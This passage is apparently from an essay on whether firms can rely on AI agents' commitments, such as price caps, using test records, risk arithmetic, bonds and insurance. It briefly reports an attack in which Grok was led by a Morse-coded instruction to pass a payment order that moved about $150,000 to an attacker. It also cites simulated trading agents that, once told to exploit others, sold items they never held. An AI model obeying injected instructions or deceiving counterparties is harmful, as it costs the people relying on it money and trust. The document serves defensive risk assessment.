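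The proof guarantees only that the recorded rating is at least 7. The hotel can still influence the photos and descriptions the expert uses. If it knows the model and the prompt, it can try thousands of descriptions privately and publish one that earns a 7. The expert is also a network that reads text from an interested party, so the original problem returns. Ciliberto and colleagues suggest testing experts on hostile examples, fixing what evidence they receive and limiting repeated attempts. These measures should help, but they don't give the kind of guarantee the budget has.

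Blocking an action can break a promise to act, just as abstaining can. Computer scientists distinguish *safety* properties, which require that something bad never happens, from *liveness* properties, which require that something good eventually happens. The Airlock's guarantees are safety properties. It could stop an automated policy from retaliating against an unapproved target, but it could not make the policy retaliate when it should.

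Deadlines are a partial exception. Between the agent's actions, the Airlock runs its own routine, which can start a refund by an agreed date without a request from the agent. An organisation could use the same mechanism to suspend an account within a minute of a recorded intrusion, provided that a program can test for the trigger and carry out the response. Even then, the guarantee covers only the start of the response, and only if the intrusion is recorded. An attacker can still avoid suspension by choosing a situation in which the detection system misses the intrusion, such as entry through a contractor's account during a backup.

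A promise to buy from anyone who quotes below a certain price is easier to enforce. The seller wants the firm to recognise the quote, so the seller has good reason to submit it on a standard form that a program can read.

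## Deciding whether to rely on the commitment

A proof that the agent cannot overpay would justify relying on the commitment, but most firms will have to decide without one. They will have a clean test record, perhaps a search for failures that found none, and some idea of who the sellers are. Passing 10,000 tests may be enough evidence to trust an agent that buys paper, yet nearly useless for deciding whether to trust one that can transfer a company's savings.

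NIST's *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments*, which the American standards agency wrote for computer security, treats accidents and attacks differently. It recommends estimating the likelihood of an accident from historical evidence, and the likelihood of an attack from the adversary's intent, capability and choice of target. For a commitment, this comes down to six questions:

1. Who influences the situation? The answer includes everyone whose text the agent reads, such as a reviewer or a courier who adds notes to an order.
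2. What can they vary? A seller who picks one of 500 forms has far less room than one who writes free text.
3. What do they know about the policy? They may have a private copy, a similar public model, or only their own past dealings with the agent.
4. What would they gain from a defection, and what would it cost them to find one?
5. How often could they repeat it before someone noticed and stopped them?
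6. What would a defection cost the party relying on the commitment, and could that party get the money back?

If nobody has both influence over the situation and a reason to misuse it, the firm can use the violation rate from its tests. Otherwise, it also needs to estimate how often hostile counterparties will turn up and how often they will succeed.

### The expected loss

Suppose the agent buys machinery in 1,000 negotiations a year, and each defection costs the firm €50,000. If the violation rate is at most 0.0003, the firm should expect at most 0.3 defections a year, costing at most €15,000. This is a fair estimate if next year's sellers behave like the ones in the tests.

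Now suppose that 2% of the negotiations are with sellers who know an offer that makes the agent overpay every time. Those 20 negotiations lead to 20 defections, which cost €1 million. The other 980 still cost up to about €15,000 in total.

To try other assumptions, let N be the number of negotiations, L the loss per defection and e the violation rate with ordinary sellers. Let h be the share of negotiations with hostile sellers, and s the share of those in which they succeed. Then

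expected loss = N × L × (h × s + (1 − h) × e).

The table gives the result for several values of h and s, with e at 0.0003.

| Negotiations with hostile sellers | They succeed 10% of the time | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | €20,000 | €40,000 | €65,000 |
| 2% | €115,000 | €515,000 | €1.01 million |
| 10% | €514,000 | €2.51 million | €5.01 million |

More random testing would hardly change most of these figures. Ten times as many clean tests would lower the estimate by at most €13,500. If 2% of negotiations are with sellers who always succeed, halving either their number or their success rate would lower it by about €500,000. Hostile sellers cost as much as all the accidental failures once they succeed in three of every 10,000 negotiations.

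However, no test report includes h or s. *BazaarBench* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how well hostile traders might do. It simulated a second-hand marketplace with 100 trading agents and varied the instructions given to 20 of them. Of the sales these 20 agents agreed to under ordinary instructions, 15.4% went through even though the item was unavailable or in worse condition than advertised. When the agents were told to exploit other traders, that share rose to 33.4%, and their average earnings rose from $20 to $33 a week. Most of the extra money came from selling items they had never held.

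This kind of cheating doesn't involve a price limit, so the figures don't apply directly to the buying agent. But they suggest that hostile sellers may succeed often but not always, and that a few lines of instructions can make an ordinary selling agent hostile. If 2% of sellers were hostile and made the buying agent overpay a third of the time, the expected loss would be about €350,000.

Sellers also react to what the firm does. NIST calls it *threat shifting* when adversaries respond to a safeguard by changing their timing, target, resources or method. A safeguard against one trick will therefore save the firm less than that trick used to cost it.

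### When the average is enough

A firm doesn't need to know much about its sellers if it can bear the largest possible loss. For example, if its agent buys stationery and cannot overpay by more than €5 per order, the firm can lose at most €5,000 on 1,000 orders, even if every seller cheats.

The tested rate is also adequate if the counterparties cannot influence the situation or know nothing that would help them misuse that influence. The firm needs a good reason to believe this, such as the agent buying only from price lists that the sellers published before the agent existed. The sellers' past honesty is a weaker reason, especially if the firm is about to publish the network.

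Repairing a flaw quickly can keep the loss affordable, even if the flaw is serious. Suppose the 20 hostile negotiations come from four sellers with five deals each. If the firm checks every invoice before dealing with the same seller again, and drops any seller who has overcharged it, each seller succeeds only once and the loss falls from €1 million to €200,000. If all four use the same trick and the firm repairs the flaw after the first overpayment, the loss is €50,000. But the sellers could make all their deals on the same day, so the firm also has to cap how much the agent can commit before someone checks the results.

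### When one defection settles the matter

Repair comes too late if a single irreversible transfer does the damage. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2026) describes two such losses in cryptocurrency. In one, a stranger asked an agent called Lobstar Wilde for about $320, and the agent sent all of its roughly 52 million tokens, reportedly by mistake. Its operator estimated that they were worth about $450,000. In the other, an attacker had the chatbot Grok decode a Morse code message containing a payment instruction. Grok passed the instruction to a bot with access to a wallet, and the bot sent the attacker about $150,000.

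For transfers like these, the firm should look at the probability of at least one defection. At a violation rate of 0.0003, that probability can be as high as 26% over 1,000 negotiations, even if no seller is hostile. If one seller knows a reliable trick, the probability is close to 100%. A firm that could not survive one defection should not rely on a test record of this size. It needs a hard limit on what the agent can transfer, enforced outside the network.

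A high average rate of retaliation may make a threat enough to deter intruders who act on impulse. If the opponent can study the policy, the organisation should look for situations where the threat is weak and work out what the opponent would gain by attacking in the weakest one it finds. An organisation that has never looked for such situations has little basis for relying on the threat.

### Bonds

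A firm that cannot rule out defections may be able to arrange compensation. Suppose it rents the buying agent from a provider. Under *verifiable agent insurance*, the system that Hua and colleagues built, the provider backs its promises with money:

1. The provider registers a rule that a program can check, such as a maximum for each payment. It also deposits money under the control of a program on a public blockchain.
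2. As the agent works, software records its actions. After each one, it sends the user a signed digital fingerprint of the record, which would reveal any later change.
3. A user who suspects a breach files a claim and puts down a bond. An independent verifier then applies the rule to the record.
4. If the verifier finds a breach, or the provider does not hand over the record within three days, the user receives a fixed payout and gets the bond back. Otherwise the provider keeps the bond.

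Hua and colleagues tried the checking on recorded runs from three sets of agent tests. It detected a violation in 63.6% of the 709 runs that contained one. Having the agents record permissions and similar facts in a structured form raised this to 79.8%. The checking gave false alarms in 6.7% of the runs without a violation, and in 7.4% with the structured records.

The detection rate varied widely with the type of rule. The system caught more than 90% of successful attacks where it could compare recipients with a list. It caught fewer than 20% of the violations by customer-service agents without the extra records, and about 60% with them. A cap on payments should be among the easier rules to check if the record includes every fee.

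At a detection rate of 79.8%, the machinery buyer's 20 defections would produce about 16 successful claims. If each pays €50,000, the provider owes €800,000. The deposit may fall far short of that, because the system requires it to cover only one payout, however many claims are expected. A provider who relied on the tested rate would expect a defection about once every three years and might think that covering one payout was enough. If the deposit covered only one, the other 15 claimants would have to wait for someone to add money.

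A bond can also give the user a reason to cause a breach. Without compensation, the firm loses whatever the seller gains, so it has no reason to help the seller. But if the provider compensates the firm in full, the firm and a friendly seller can stage a €50,000 overpayment, claim €50,000 from the provider and split it. The claimant's bond does not deter them, because the agent did break the rule.

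Hua and colleagues accept claims from users who tried to make the agent break its promises, because they think it should keep them even then. They also point out that a provider who knows a reliable trick can use it in its own sessions and empty the deposit before real users file their claims. Everyone would see the emptied deposit, so the provider could do this only once before losing its reputation.

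The claimant's bond is more useful against baseless claims. At a false-alarm rate of 7.4% and a payout of €50,000, a user who blindly filed claims after sessions without a breach would break even with a bond of about €4,000, so a provider should ask for more.

### Insurance premiums

Commercial insurers face the same problem when they set a price. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) multiply the cost of an incident by its probability per unit of use and by the amount of use, then adjust for the system's safeguards, the sector, the risk of many claims at once and the insurer's profit. They suggest that until insurers have enough claims data, they estimate the probability from tests under expected conditions and use hostile tests to find out how large a loss could become.

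That division works for accidents, but a hostile seller can make losses more frequent as well as larger. At the tested rate, the machinery buyer's premium would be about €16,700, including a 10% profit margin and no other adjustments. If 2% of the negotiations are with sellers who always succeed, the insurer will pay out about €1 million, or 60 times what it collected.

The adjustment for safeguards can correct some of this. Trout and colleagues recommend charging less for defences that reliably separate outside text from the agent's instructions than for filters that a creative attacker can get round. The insurer still has to estimate how many attackers there will be, and its own policy may affect that number. Trout and colleagues note that insurance against crime can encourage crime, and a seller may feel freer to exploit a buyer whose losses someone else will cover. *When Agent Automation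 Becomes Profitable* (2026) adds that high-risk users tend to buy the most cover.

Claims may also arrive together. If 100 insured firms use the same agent and a trick that works on it becomes public, an insurer that expected 30 claims in a year could receive 2,000. Spreading the risk over many customers doesn't help if they all rely on an agent with the same flaw.

Provoked losses can still be insured. Insurers already cover burglary and cyberattacks, and they can cap each claim, require security measures and make customers bear part of every loss. A customer who bears a fifth of each loss has reason to check invoices, but would still profit from staging a claim. Insurers may also reduce losses. Trout and colleagues cite a survey of German businesses in which cyber losses rose by about 70% over four years for insured firms, compared with 250% across the economy. Part of that difference may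 be because careful firms are more likely to buy insurance.

### Weighing the best case against the worst

The firm still has to choose without knowing how many sellers are hostile. Brown and Cox recommend considering every set of attack probabilities that fits what the defender knows, and choosing the action whose worst-case expected loss is smallest. This can lead a firm to give up a useful agent because of a remote danger. *Adversarial Risk Analysis (Overview)* (2020) describes an alternative in which the defender models how the opponent thinks, assigns probabilities to the opponent's choices and maximises its own expected benefit. But the firm would then rely on guesses about people who hide their intentions.

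Fudenberg and Liang (2026), in *Friend or Foe*, combine the two extremes using a weight w between 0 and 1:

value = w × worst-case payoff + (1 − w) × best-case payoff.

They apply this to an AI that may share its user's aims or oppose them. In their example, a treatment helps four patients in nine. Each success counts as +1, each failure as −1, and leaving a patient untreated as 0. The user lets the AI choose which four-ninths of the patients to treat and puts no limit on its information. An AI that shares the user's aims picks exactly the patients whom the treatment helps, for an average payoff of 4/9. An AI that opposes them picks only patients whom the treatment harms, for −4/9. With w = 5/8, the value is −1/9, so treating nobody would be better.

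Limited use of the AI is better still. Suppose the user restricts the AI's information so that the treatment would help at least a third of any group of patients it can distinguish, and lets it treat only one patient in six. The best case is now 1/6. In the worst case, the treatment helps a third of the treated patients and harms the rest, which gives 1/6 × (1/3 − 2/3) = −1/18. With the same w, the value is 1/36. Limited use is better than treating nobody for any w below 3/4, while unrestricted use is better than treating nobody only for w below 1/2.

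Fudenberg and Liang also show that when there are several groups of patients, a cautious user should first delegate decisions about the groups where the treatment's success rate is closest to 50%. If a treatment helps only one patient in ten, a hostile AI will mostly harm the patients it picks, however little it knows about them. If the treatment helps nearly half, limits on the AI's information can make even a hostile AI's choices do nearly as much good as harm.

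The buying firm can use the same arithmetic, since a hostile seller can exploit the agent's freedom at the firm's expense. Suppose the agent saves €200 of staff time per negotiation, and the firm assumes that at worst 2% of negotiations are with sellers who always succeed. The firm could also restrict the agent to 600 small orders, where it can overpay by at most €1,000 per order, and leave the rest to staff.

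| Choice | Best case | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| No agent | €0 | €0 |
| Agent handles all 1,000 negotiations | €185,000 | −€815,000 |
| Agent handles 600 small orders | €120,000 | €108,000 |

Letting the agent handle everything is the best choice only if the firm gives the worst case a weight below about 7%. No evidence can establish the right weight, so a firm could pick one to justify what it already wanted to do. Reporting this break-even weight and letting others judge is more honest.

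The worst case is also an assumption. If 10% of negotiations were with hostile sellers, full use would lose €4.8 million, while the restricted agent would still be €60,000 ahead. The restricted agent loses money only when hostile sellers account for more than about a fifth of its orders, so the firm can choose it without a precise estimate of how many there are.

### Wording the claim

Readers can only do such calculations if the published evidence is clear about what it covers. A violation rate needs a named distribution, a version of the agent and a definition of a breach:

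> "We drew 10,000 negotiations independently from our purchase records for 2021–2025, and a fixed program played the seller. Version 3 of the agent never agreed to a total charge, including fees, above the limit. At 95% confidence, its violation rate in negotiations drawn this way is below 0.03%. This figure does not cover sellers who choose their offers to make the agent overpay."

For a search that found nothing, the effort and access matter most, along with any evidence that the method can find flaws:

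> "Two engineers with a full copy of version 3 spent 300 hours and €40,000 of computing looking for an offer that would make it overpay. They rewrote past offers automatically and trained a program to negotiate against the agent. They found no such offer, although the same methods found one for version 2 within four hours. A longer search or a different method might still succeed."

A guarantee for every situation should come with its assumptions:

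> "Whatever a seller writes, the payment system will not pay more than €100 per unit, including fees. This assumes that the published payment software runs unchanged, that its order records are accurate, that the bank adds no charges, and that the agent has no other way to pay. The guarantee does not cover debts the agent takes on by signing a contract."

Each claim also needs a date, since new attacks and changes to the system can make it obsolete.

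Overclaiming is easy with a deterrent threat, because its owner wants it to sound certain. An organisation might announce: "Our system retaliated in all 10,000 simulated intrusions, so any attacker faces at least a 99.97% chance of retaliation." The tests support that figure only for intrusions drawn at random from the simulator, and an attacker can choose when and how to break in. A correct version would be:

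> "Our system retaliated in all 10,000 intrusions we drew at random from our simulator. At 95% confidence, it fails to retaliate in fewer than 0.03% of intrusions drawn this way. We have not searched for situations in which it fails, and an attacker who does may find one."
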